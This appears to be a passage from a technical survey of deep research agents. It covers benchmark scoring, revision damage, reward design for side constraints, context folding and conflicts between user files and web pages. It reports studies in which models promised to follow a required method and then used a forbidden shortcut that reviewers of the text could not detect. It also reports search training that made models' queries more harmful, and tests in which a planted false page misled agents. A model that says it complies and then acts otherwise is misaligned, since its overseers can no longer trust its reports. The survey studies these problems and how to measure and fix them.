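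Simply asking an agent to check its work is much less effective. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five research agents to reflect on their reports and revise them, without saying what was wrong. After revision, four of the five covered the same amount of the required content or less. Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations in 68% of cases, which would make a compliant heat-pump report break the citation rule.

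### What revisions break

Agents also damage reports when they get specific feedback. Chen and colleagues scored each report against an expert checklist, then had a model write feedback about one missing item or about the formatting. The agents carried out about nine in ten of these requests, but they also damaged parts of the report that the feedback hadn't mentioned. The break rate measures this:

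$\text{break rate} = \frac{\text{covered items whose score fell after revision}}{\text{all items covered before revision}}$

It averaged 31% after feedback on content and 21% after feedback on format. If the heat-pump report covered 20 required points and the user asked for one more, the agent would on average weaken or remove about six of the original 20. A point that drops from full to half coverage counts as broken, so some of these losses are partial.

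Perplexity's agent also lost earlier repairs. It made about 90% of the requested additions in each round, but after three rounds only 66% of all the additions were still in the report, even though the earlier feedback was still in its context. The harness therefore has to retest items that have already passed.

Sending all the corrections together also works better. OpenAI's agent covered 59% of the checklist when it received three missing items one at a time over three rounds, and 64% when it received three in one message. All five agents did better with a single message. Perplexity's improved the most, from 53% to 69%.

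Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One turned the feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model chosen for following instructions well. These are the results for feedback on one missing item, in percent:

| Revision method | OpenAI agent's break rate | DR Tulu's break rate |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 29.6 | 25.6 |
| Edit plan | 16.1 | 14.1 |
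| Separate reviser | 10.7 | 9.5 |

The separate reviser damaged the content least but the citations most. In the first drafts by OpenAI's agent, sources supported 74.6% of the cited claims. That share fell by 22.2 percentage points after an ordinary revision and by 30.4 with the separate reviser. A harness could compare the two versions and reject changes outside the passages that failed, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They also used smaller models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and newer ones may do less damage.

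### How benchmarks score instruction following

DeepResearch Bench, one of the best-known tests of research reports, has a model score each report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) gives the formula, which compares the report with a strong reference report:

$S = 100 \times \frac{S_{report}}{S_{report} + S_{reference}}$

A score of 50 means the report and the reference are equally good. In one example, a report scored 52.77 on instruction following, which puts it about 12% above the reference on this formula. The score doesn't show how many instructions the report broke. Instruction following is also defined narrowly, as whether a report keeps to the topic and answers the questions. The heat-pump report could do both and still ignore the price list.

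ResearchRubrics is closer to a checklist. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), it has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria written by experts, covering both stated and implied requirements. *Dr.Credit* (2026) explains that a report's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all positive weights. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights. A report that earns 8 of 10 possible points but has a fault worth −4 scores (8 − 4) / 10, or 40%. *LifeSearch* (2026) uses 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria, about 20 per task, and marks whether the user stated each requirement and whether it is essential.

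When Chen and colleagues applied the ResearchRubrics criteria with partial credit, first drafts covered between 58.5% and 70.9% of what the experts wanted. Perplexity's agent scored highest, but its reports were about twice as long as the others', and the scoring didn't penalise length. An agent could therefore gain points by ignoring a 1,200-word limit.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, scored how well reports on 50 expert tasks fulfilled the request. Their scale runs from 1 to 10:

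| Model | No search | With search | Deep research system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.54 | 5.50 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.08 | 4.57 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.03 | 4.22 | 4.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.96 | – | 4.66 |

OpenAI's system scored highest among the deep research systems, at 4.79. Reports often failed to state what they covered, left out and assumed.

Each model fulfilled the request better when it wrote without searching, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.2. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can blur the definition of the problem. This fits the idea that reading web pages makes a model follow its brief less closely, but a deep research system also differs from a plain model in its prompts and stages of work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pages. Searching greatly improved the evidence in the reports. GPT-5.2 also judged the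 reports, which may have raised its score.

These models all date from 2025. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than its earlier models, but its guide gives no score for research reports.

### Instructions that leave no trace in the report

A report can pass every check of its text even if the agent broke a rule while producing it. Shin studied instructions about method, such as opening each of 50 files individually. The models had a tool that could process the files in a batch, and a log recorded which tools they used. With the plainest wording of the task, all six models ignored the required method in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it all ten times, then used the batch tool each time.

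The prompt's wording made a large difference. When it explicitly prohibited batch reading, four of the six models complied in 90–100% of sessions, but GPT-4o never complied and Llama 3.3 complied in only 10%. One correction fixed all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%.

Compliance also depended on whether the work would be visible in the answer. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions, but found and masked personal data before analysing a file in only 4%, even though that task offered no batch tool as a shortcut. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards what a model writes and not what it does, and argues that this makes a gap between promise and behaviour inevitable. But Shin's proof shows only that such training doesn't favour the compliant method. A model may still choose that method,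 and the high compliance with an explicit ban suggests that it often will.

Shin also concludes that if a run that followed the method and one that didn't could produce the same text, nobody can tell them apart from the text alone. Nine people read only the models' answers, and their majority verdict correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Language models did better, averaging 40–53% correct verdicts, while checks of the tool log were at least 95% accurate. The final check on the heat-pump report should therefore include the log. OpenAI's research models return a list of their searches, so code can look for the client's name in every query and reliably detect a leak, though too late to prevent it.

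### Priorities that leave the criteria open

A user can also state a priority without saying how to judge it. Sharma and Suchdev had two agents, one built on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. One version of the prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth, another asked for special attention to resilience, and a third gave no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, for 36 runs in all.

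No agent asked what the priority meant. Of the 24 reports with a priority, 21 focused on it, but they judged it in different ways. Four of OpenAI's growth reports ranked the companies on growth while taking risk or predictability into account, and all four favoured Microsoft. Two of Anthropic's growth reports ranked them by how fast each was growing, and both favoured Alphabet. All nine reports that ranked the companies on resilience chose Microsoft, but OpenAI's cited Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles, while Anthropic's cited its credit ratings.

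Reports that reached opposite conclusions would all pass a checklist item on whether the report gave special attention to growth. Sharma and Suchdev didn't ask any users which criteria they had in mind, so the study doesn't show that a report went against its user's wishes. They also made only a single comparison, on one day. They suggest that agents show users their proposed criteria before the research begins, so that users can change them. If the heat-pump user asked for the best value, they could then say whether they meant a low price or low running costs.

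The priority had less effect on the searches. The Anthropic agent's search wording varied with the priority, but the OpenAI agent's showed no detectable change. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, found a similar pattern with five model families and 24 tasks. They gave agents the same task for two versions of a user who differed in one relevant fact. The pair of results scored 1 if each leaned towards its own user's situation, 0 if there was no difference, and −1 if they were reversed.

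Search requests averaged 0.15 and final recommendations 0.83, though the two averages are on different scales. Among the pairs where the judge could classify both reports, 28 showed no difference in their searches, and in 27 of those the recommendations still differed in the expected direction. However, the judge could classify only 62.7% of the pairs of final reports. The human check of the judge's labels is also limited, because its totals are extrapolated from an audit of 13 items.

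An agent may therefore apply the user's priority when it writes the report, even if its queries never mention it. Someone checking the heat-pump run should look at the criteria in the report, because generic queries don't show that the agent has dropped the user's priority.

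## Training agents to stay on the request over long searches

Besides adding reminders, filters and checks, developers can train the model itself for long searches, either by having it imitate good research runs or by rewarding its own successful ones. This training can teach an agent to keep its context short and its searches on topic. It may also teach the agent to obey side constraints, depending on what the developers reward.

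### How a research run earns its reward

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), each training step goes like this:

1. The model makes several complete research runs on the same question.
2. A judge scores each run, often with 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
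4. It adjusts the model so that what it wrote in the better runs becomes likelier, and what it wrote in the worse runs becomes less likely.

The result of the comparison is called the run's advantage:

$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$

where $r_i$ is the score of run $i$ and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Every plan, query and note in a run gets the same advantage. The adjustment skips the text of web pages, because the model didn't write it.

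Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces*, used this method and suspect that it mostly rewards short runs. Long runs often involve repeated failed searches, so they seldom end in a right answer. If so, the model gets little useful practice at working late in a run, when the most text has piled up since the brief. A stronger model examined 1,000 failed runs by several research agents and linked 61.6% of them to trouble with long contexts, such as claims that the retrieved pages didn't support.

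One remedy is an extra stage of training that turns an agent's earlier runs into reading exercises of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each exercise contains the full pages the agent found, and the model has to answer from them without searching. The extra stage raised scores on three search benchmarks by an average of 7.3% relative to ordinary reinforcement learning, although the reward was still based only on the answer.

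### A right answer from a run that broke a rule

Suppose a training question asks which of the three heat-pump suppliers offers the longest warranty, and the operator bans the client's name from search queries. The model makes four runs. Runs 1 and 2 find the right answer, but run 2 puts the client's name in a query. A reward for the answer alone gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so runs 1 and 2 both get +0.5, and the query with the client's name becomes likelier along with everything else in run 2. (Dividing by the standard deviation would change the size of these numbers but not their signs.)

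Taking half of run 2's score away doesn't reverse this:

| Score of run 2 | Group average | Run 1 | Run 2 | Runs 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.67 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

For run 2 to become less likely, its score $s$ has to be below the group average:

$s < \frac{1 + s + 0 + 0}{4}$, which gives $s < \frac{1}{3}$

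So the penalty has to be more than two thirds of the reward for a right answer. That threshold depends on how the other runs did. In a group of $G$ runs, if the others average $m$, the advantage before division is

$s - \frac{s + (G-1)m}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}(s - m)$

This is negative only if $s$ is below $m$. Any deduction is enough on an easy question, where the other three runs all score 1, but on a hard question, where they all score 0, the rule-breaking run needs a score below 0. A score of 0 would leave all four runs equal, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Since long searches tend to come with hard questions, a developer who wants the model to follow the rule should make the penalty larger than the reward for the answer.

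A smaller penalty could still help over many updates. When run 2 scores 0.5, run 1's advantage is five times run 2's, so compliant runs should gradually become more likely relative to the others. But no penalty works if every run in the group breaks the rule and loses the same amount, because the average falls by that amount too. This could easily happen with instructions about method. With the plainest wording, the models in Shin's tests ignored the required method in all 60 sessions, which would leave GRPO with no compliant run to reinforce. The developer would first need to get some compliant runs, for example by adding an explicit ban to the prompt.

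### Learning to fold the context

Penalties can also target part of a run. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, used them to train an agent to manage its own context, a job that the methods described earlier mostly leave to the harness. The agent has two extra tools, called branch and return:

1. In its main thread, the agent plans the search. It calls branch with instructions for one subtask, such as finding the warranty terms of all three suppliers.
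2. Inside the branch it searches and reads pages, but it can't open further branches.
3. It calls return with a message that describes the outcome.
4. The harness removes the branch's searches and pages from the context and adds the message to the main thread.

A branch starts with the text of the main thread, including the user's question, so a ban in that question would still be in the context when the agent wrote its queries. An ordinary sub-agent receives only what the main agent passes on.

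Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on 680 questions from BrowseComp-Plus and tested it on another 150. The model made eight runs per question, with a context limit of about 32,000 tokens and up to ten branches. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. Three penalties applied to particular stretches of text:

| Problem | Penalty | Text it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| The main thread fills more than half the context limit | −1 | The main thread, except the steps that open a branch |
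| A branch does work outside its subtask | −0.2 | That branch |
| A tool call fails | −1 | That step |

The advantage of token $t$ in run $i$ is then

$A_{i,t} = \frac{\max(0,\ R_i + Q_{i,t}) - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$

where $R_i$ is the score for the answer, $Q_{i,t}$ is the penalty (0 if there is none), and $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation. A penalty can't take a score below 0, and the average uses the scores before any penalty. A penalty of −1 therefore always makes the text it applies to less likely in a correct run, even if the other seven runs failed. The penalty for straying from the subtask is much weaker. If four of the eight runs are right, a stray branch in a correct run still gets 0.8 − 0.5, or +0.3 before division. With seven right, the average is 0.875 and the result turns negative. In a failed run none of the penalties has any effect, because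 the score is already 0.

These are the results on the test questions. The versions without folding had ten times as large a context limit.

| Version | Correct | Runs finished within the limit | Length of main thread (tokens) | Branches that kept to their subtask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No folding, untrained | 47.8% | – | – | – |
| No folding, trained | 54.0% | – | – | – |
| Folding, untrained | 42.0% | 80.6% | 12,195 | 77.4% |
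| Folding, rewarded for answers only | 56.7% | 73.8% | 22,285 | 76.2% |
| Folding, with penalties | 62.0% | 93.5% | 7,752 | 89.5% |

Folding raised the trained model's score by 8 points, or 12 of the 150 questions, but lowered the score without training. The fourth row is the most relevant to following instructions. Rewarding only the answers raised accuracy by almost 15 points, but context management, which the reward didn't measure, got worse. The main thread nearly doubled in length, and fewer runs finished.

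The penalties corrected this. Branches also kept to their subtasks more often, even though a deduction of 0.2 seldom turns an advantage negative. This is consistent with small penalties adding up over many updates, but the other two penalties may also have contributed.

The test for stray branches comes closest to a reward for following instructions, but it checks instructions that the agent wrote itself. GPT-5-nano compared a branch's assignment with the message the branch returned. If the branch put a client's name in a search query, the name would normally appear in neither text, so the test would miss it.

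### Other ways to learn the same skill

The trained agent in *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites its history at every step. It can condense the latest step into a note or merge several steps into one conclusion, while the user's question always stays in full. Older notes can stay separate, which avoids the loss of information that builds up when a harness repeatedly summarises its own summaries.

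*LongSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent five operations. The agent can leave the context alone, summarise any range of steps, delete a step, go back to an earlier point with a note on why the search failed, or keep an exact excerpt of a page. To keep an excerpt, the model marks only where the passage begins and ends, and the harness copies it. Exact copying would suit a price or a warranty term, which a summary could misstate.

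In *ACM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026), the harness saves the original text to disk when the agent compresses its context, and the agent can query the saved text later. After a reset, the agent in *Traverse* restarts from the user's question and its own notes, and can look up further details in its stored notes.

AgentFold and LongSeeker learned only by imitation. LongSeeker trained on 10,000 runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 used the five operations. For ACM, a larger model reviewed the smaller model's own runs. It inserted a compression where the search had started to repeat itself, and replaced compressions that came too early with another search or an answer. The smaller model continued from each correction, then learned to match the larger model's probabilities for every token it had written.

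*Traverse* added reinforcement learning after imitation learning. Each reset splits a run into segments, and the final score doesn't show which segments contributed to it. An early segment may have been a dead end from which the agent later recovered. On 185 BrowseComp questions, the model scored 60.4% after imitation learning. Reinforcement learning that gave every segment the run's final result lowered this to 51.7%, while training only on the last segment raised it to 65.2%. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) address a related problem, which is that each summary changes what the model sees afterwards. They compute separate training signals for summaries and actions.

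Training only on the last segment would be a poor way to teach a side constraint. If the agent leaked the client's name in a query before its first reset, the penalty would apply only to the last segment, which might contain no leak, and training would not correct the query that leaked the name.

The table gives each agent's accuracy in percent, next to the same model without the method where the main results allow it:

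| Agent | Training | Benchmark | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Folding | Reinforcement learning | BrowseComp-Plus | 54.0 | 62.0 |
| ACM | A larger model's corrections | BrowseComp-Plus | 57.0 | 72.7 |
| *Traverse* | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | BrowseComp | 61.0 | 72.8 |
| LongSeeker | Imitation | BrowseComp | – | 61.5 |
| AgentFold | Imitation | BrowseComp | – | 36.2 |

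Only Context-Folding was compared with a baseline that had the same kind of search training, so the gains for ACM and *Traverse* also include whatever their models learned about searching in general. ACM's memory tools alone raised its score from 57.0% to 63.5%, and training added the remaining 9.2 points. On DeepSearchQA, a benchmark that ACM wasn't trained on, the tools added 3.8 points and training only 2.0. Full context resets also contributed to LongSeeker's score. In a separate comparison on DeepSeek-V3.2, LongSeeker's five operations did better than summaries or full resets for the same number of steps.

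*Traverse* also found that the agent scored 65.2% when it chose its own resets and 55.0% when they were automatic. But the agent typically made its first reset at about 67,500 tokens, while the automatic version waited until about 231,000. Xia and colleagues found that an earlier trigger makes an agent search more and give up less, so some of the ten-point difference may come from resetting sooner. An automatic reset at 67,500 tokens would have been a fairer comparison.

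### Rewards built from checklists

A research report has no single right answer, so developers base the agent's reward on a checklist. In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) create the checklist before the research request. A model splits a topic into narrower and narrower questions and finds documents that answer each one. The narrowest questions become checklist items, and the model then writes a request that covers them. This order avoids the common problem of checklists that test things the request never asked for or miss things it did.

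Each item has a weight and is either factual, with documents to support it, or logical, which covers comparison and reasoning. A judge scores the report on each item, and the weighted average becomes half of the reward:

$R = 0.5R_{checklist} + 0.2R_{format} + 0.2R_{citations} + 0.1R_{search}$

Zhu and colleagues built about 9,000 of these pairs. Their 8-billion-parameter model matched or beat DR Tulu, a similar model that also learned from checklists, while using about a thirteenth as much computing time for reinforcement learning.

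None of the four parts is designed to test a user's or operator's side constraints. The factual and logical items concern what the report should contain. The format score checks whether the output has the structure the harness expects, so it doesn't cover a 1,200-word limit. The citation score would at least encourage an agent to follow the operator's rule on citing figures. The search score rewards sufficient use of the search tools, and more queries mean more chances to leak a name.

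A developer could add the rules as checklist items, but with ten equally weighted items, each would be worth only 0.05 of the total reward. A run that used a 2023 source and covered one extra fact would score the same as a run that followed the date rule and missed the fact. By the four-run calculation, a deduction of 0.05 would rarely push a good report below the others in its group. A serious rule would work better as a condition on the whole reward, so that a report that broke it scored below any compliant one. The judge would also need the log of the run to catch a leaked name.

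### How search training can weaken refusals

Models learn in earlier training to refuse harmful requests. A reward for correct answers to factual questions doesn't test whether they still do, and some evidence suggests that training with this reward makes them refuse less often.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching. After training, the models refused harmful requests about as firmly as before. They often turned such a request into a harmless search, such as one for the legal consequences of a crime. But when something made the models start a search before they could refuse, their queries were much more harmful than the original models' queries in the same situation. The safety score for the Qwen models' queries was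 up to 68.6% lower. Yang and colleagues think this happens because the training rewards queries that closely match the request, since those find the answer, and this competes with the models' earlier tendency to reword harmful requests.

They also found a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to harmful queries. Penalizing movement in that direction restored safety to its original level, with little loss of accuracy and no harmful examples in the training data. They tested this only against the same trigger that had exposed the problem.

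Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, measured how often models gave harmful answers without such a trigger. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time with no search tool and 27.3% with one. Search training with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, raised the rate to 36.3%. Training with GRPO lowered it to 20.0%, whereas in Yang and colleagues' tests GRPO did more damage than PPO. So search training doesn't always make a model less safe, and here access to search raised the rate more than the training did. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, was no more harmful with search than without it. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and commercial agents may have further safeguards.

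Blocking unsafe queries in software barely helped, reducing the PPO model's rate from 36.3% to 31.1%. Zhan and colleagues got much further by mixing harmful requests into the training and changing the reward for them. Unsafe answers lost points, and safe answers earned more the more helpful they were. The reward also scored each search query, with a small bonus for a safe one and a larger deduction for an unsafe one. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on the same requests:

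| Reward used in training | Harmful answers | Runs that searched | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to ordinary questions only | 36.3% | 68.6% | 2.24 |
| Plus safe answers | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.61 |
| Plus safe and helpful answers | 5.8% | 27.9% | 2.36 |
| Plus safe and helpful answers, and safe queries | 0.2% | 4.9% | 2.65 |

Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Rewarding only safe answers made the agent less helpful and nearly stopped it from searching. Adding the score for queries to the rewards for safe and helpful answers, even at a very low weight, made the agent safer and more helpful. The same kind of reward would suit an operator's ban on client names, since the ban also applies to individual queries, and a simple text search could replace the judge.

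## When web pages displace the material a user supplied

Rewards and filters work best for rules about what an agent does. The heat-pump user also gave an instruction about evidence, which was to treat the prices in the attached list as authoritative. Even without an attacker, an agent can use a web price instead, and the report will still look well sourced because the web price comes with a citation.

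### Why a file can lose out

The user's price list is one document among 60 web pages. The pages dilute the attention the list gets and give the agent many more places to find a price. The agent also reads them after the list, so by the time it writes the report, a harness that favours recent text may have cut the list down to a line in a summary.

Many web pages will also have newer dates than the user's price list. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) used synthetic cases to test how language models settle conflicts between written summaries, figures and the output of outside tools. The models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. If research agents behave the same way, they could choose a November web page over a January price list that the user has vouched for. They might also discount the list if it isn't labeled with a source. In *Whose Facts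 Win?* (2026), models preferred claims with a named source to claims without one, and ranked governments above newspapers and newspapers above individuals.

Web pages also repeat one another. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant whose answers had passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the answer cited several web addresses that traced back to a single original source. Three comparison sites that copied one wholesaler's price would likewise look like three sources.

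Agents rely more on such third-party pages when they can't read a company's own site. Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026), in *AX is the New AEO*, compared 1,056 businesses and found that agents built their answers from the business's own pages 78% of the time when the site was easy for software to read, and 56% when it wasn't. (Their company rates websites on this, so it has an interest in the result.)

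Finally, a search engine returns pages that match the agent's words. A query for the price of a 12-kilowatt heat pump brings up pages that use that phrase, while the user's list may identify the same unit only by a product code. The results then influence the next query. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave two fairly small models a fixed pool of studies for each of 200 review questions and changed only whether supporting or opposing studies came first. Each study had a score from −1 to 1 for the direction of its evidence. Changing the order moved the average score of the studies the agent read by 0.24.

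An agent may answer without opening a page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, gave seven model configurations the same search results. Depending on the model, 2.6% to 76.0% of searches ended in an answer based only on the short excerpts in the results list. Those answers were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it.

### Early evidence and repeated evidence

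Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, studied which retrieved passages agents use. They tested six agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, on DeepHalluBench, their benchmark of 100 tasks selected because they tend to produce unsupported claims. They grouped each agent's retrieved passages into clusters with similar content, and counted a cluster as used if the agent drew on at least one passage in it.

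The agents used far fewer passages from the later stages of a run, even when those passages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this an anchor effect. It should make an agent more likely to use the price list if it reads the list before the web pages, so reading the list first isn't purely a disadvantage. But the benchmark included no user files, so it didn't test whether the effect protects them.

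The agents were also more likely to use repeated evidence. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, they ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer repeated evidence, but their method of counting use could produce this gap without any preference. If an agent used each passage with a probability of 6%, it would ignore a cluster of three passages with probability $0.94^3$, or 83%, and a cluster of five with probability $0.94^5$, or 73%. Either way, a price that appears only in the user's list has fewer chances to reach the report than one that appears on five websites.

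### Agents with both files and the web

Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR³-Eval*, tested agents that had both user files and web pages. Volunteers contributed sets of real files, including documents, images and videos, which became 100 tasks with an average of 2.24 files each. For every task, the researchers built a fixed collection of web pages to stand in for the open web. It contained three kinds of page:

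- Supportive pages held the evidence needed for the answer.
- Distractor pages came from the same searches but were outdated, one-sided or inaccurate.
- Noise pages came from searches on related but unhelpful keywords.

The collections ranged from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Every size included all the supportive pages, so a larger collection only added distractors and noise. The researchers wrote each request after choosing the evidence, and kept it only if an agent would need both the files and the web to answer it. They then measured how many of the key points from each source reached the report, in percent:

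| Model | Points from files, 64k | Points from files, 512k | Points from web, 64k | Points from web, 512k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.8 | 60.8 | 55.3 | 41.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.9 | 42.9 | 37.7 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 30.9 | 29.2 |

The extra pages made evidence harder to find on the web but had almost no effect on finding it in the user's files. The agent's design may have kept the pages from displacing the files. One sub-agent searched the pages for at most five rounds, another read the files, and both returned only short summaries to the main agent, so an eightfold larger collection didn't put eight times as much text in the main agent's context. Xie and colleagues also don't describe any tasks in which a web page contradicted a user's file.

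They sorted the causes of failure into three types: retrieval errors, where the agent missed key information; reasoning errors, where it found the information but misused it; and hallucinations, where it wrote something from the model's memory that the sources didn't support. Hallucination was the main cause for most of the five models they analysed. A report could follow its instructions well and still be unreliable. Qwen3-235B met about 79% of the checklist items drawn from the request, but sources supported only about half of its claims.

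*DRBench* (2025) comes closer to reporting displacement. Its 100 tasks combine a company's internal files with web research, and the paper says its agent often relied on web content or the model's own knowledge instead of the files. With GPT-4o, the agent's reports contained only 13–16% of the facts the researchers had planted in the files. OpenAI's deep research system, which received the files directly, recovered only 41.96%. These scores show that agents omit much of the supplied material, but they don't explain why. The agents also did badly on the web, where none found the outside facts the tasks called for.

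*DRNOISE* (2026) is a more controlled test, though its records are in a searchable collection rather than a user's attachment. The agent can work out the answer to each of the 100 questions from several records, such as delivery logs and certificates. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking page that stated a wrong answer outright. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 always retrieved at least one truthful record, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1.

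When the researchers put all the records directly into GPT-5.4's context, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly despite the false page. So an agent may still follow a price list reliably if the whole list is in its context when it writes. The test context was short, though, with about 17 records per question.

Models sometimes favor the supplied text over a web page when they shouldn't. Walters and colleagues gave three open models a fact sheet with a footballer's former club and a Wikipedia page with his current one, then asked where he played. The models sometimes answered with the old club. When one model, Qwen3-8B, made this mistake, the new club ranked above the old one partway through the model's layers but fell below it in the last few. However, the models could have learned the old club in training, so the test can't show whether they relied on the fact sheet or on memory.

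Direct evidence of displacement is limited because none of these experiments combined a user's file, an instruction to the agent to prefer that file, and web pages that contradicted it.

### Whether the listed price is true

When a price on the web differs from the one the user supplied, the agent must decide separately which price is correct and which one the user asked it to use.

The first is a matter of probability. Suppose the odds are 19 to 1 that a listed price is right, which is a probability of 95%. The agent then finds a page with a different price. Suppose such a page is three times as likely to turn up if the list is wrong as it is if the list is right. The page then counts 3 to 1 against the list, and the agent divides the odds by 3. With $k$ independent pages of this kind, the odds that the list is right become

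$\frac{19}{3^k}$ to 1

| Independent contrary pages | Odds that the list is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 6.3 to 1 | 86% |
| 2 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |
| 3 | 0.7 to 1 | 41% |

Three independent pages are enough to make the listed price more likely wrong than right. But if all three copied their price from one source, they count as one page, and the listed price is still 86% likely to be right. An agent that counts web addresses instead of sources would reject a price that is probably correct. Copying can happen by accident, or someone can deliberately make several pages agree.

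Pages can share an error without copying each other. If the list shows trade prices and three shops each show their own retail price, all three will differ from the list for the same reason. If the supplier changes its prices every quarter, the agent should also start with odds lower than 19 to 1 that an old list is right.

### Trust the context, trust the model, or set a prior

The calculation starts from an explicit prior, the probability that a source is right, set before the agent sees the conflicting evidence. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) argue for this approach over two simpler rules. They study conflicts between text in a model's context and what the model learned in training.

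One rule is to trust the context over the model's memory, because retrieved text can be newer and more specific. But in 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because its model had repeated a joke from a forum. The opposite rule, trusting the model's memory, would have avoided that mistake, but that memory is reliable mainly for well-known subjects and can't include a heat-pump price that changed last month.

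Some methods give the context more weight the more it disagrees with the model. Pham and Tran point out that the size of a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. They tested one such method, AdaCAD, by giving Llama-3.1-8B a false context for questions it could answer correctly by itself. The model answered incorrectly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD and 19.9% without it.

Their alternative multiplies two ratios:

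$\frac{P(\text{context right} \mid E)}{P(\text{model right} \mid E)} = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{context right})}{P(E \mid \text{model right})}$

The first ratio on the right is the prior, which compares how often the context is right in such conflicts with how often the model is. The second compares how well the evidence $E$ fits each possibility. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, an answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of $2q - 1$, so the system should answer only when $q$ is above one half.

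A fixed rule can't adjust in this way. If a share $\pi$ of contexts is right, its expected score is

$S(\pi) = \pi S_{right} + (1 - \pi) S_{wrong}$

Pham and Tran measured scores as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With one model, methods that followed the context scored about 70 when the context was right and −65 when it was wrong. Such a method would average about 63 if 95% of contexts were right, but only 2.5 if half were. On GRACE, Pham and Tran's own benchmark, their system scored 45.3 overall with that model, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. Their system had no advantage on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

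The comparison across different proportions of correct contexts depends on someone telling the system the true proportion, which is hard to know on the open web. GRACE also compares a context with a model's memory, not a user's file with a web page. The reasoning also applies to the second case, and a user may even be able to supply the prior, for example by mentioning that they checked the list with the suppliers last week.

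### Which price the user asked for

The heat-pump user didn't say how likely the listed prices were to be right. They said to treat them as the figures of record. They might have negotiated a discount, or the report might have to match a budget that already uses those prices. The agent can't find out either from the web. So the report should use the listed price and flag the discrepancy, even if three independent pages have cut the probability to 41%:

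*Price list: €9,400. The supplier's website showed €9,900 on 2 December.*

If the higher price would change which supplier is cheapest, the report should say that too. Switching to €9,900 without telling the user would disobey them, but they would probably want to know about the higher price, so the report shouldn't print €9,400 without mentioning it. If the user had attached the list without saying how to use it, the choice would depend mainly on which price was more likely to be correct.

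*Era by Eon* (2026) illustrates how much it helps to name the authoritative source. In one of its tests on company data, several records gave conflicting amounts, but a field in one record named the system the company relied on. Claude Fable 5.1 found that field in every run. In two other questions, nothing identified the right record, and twelve agents gave one correct answer in a total of 72 runs. The questions also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

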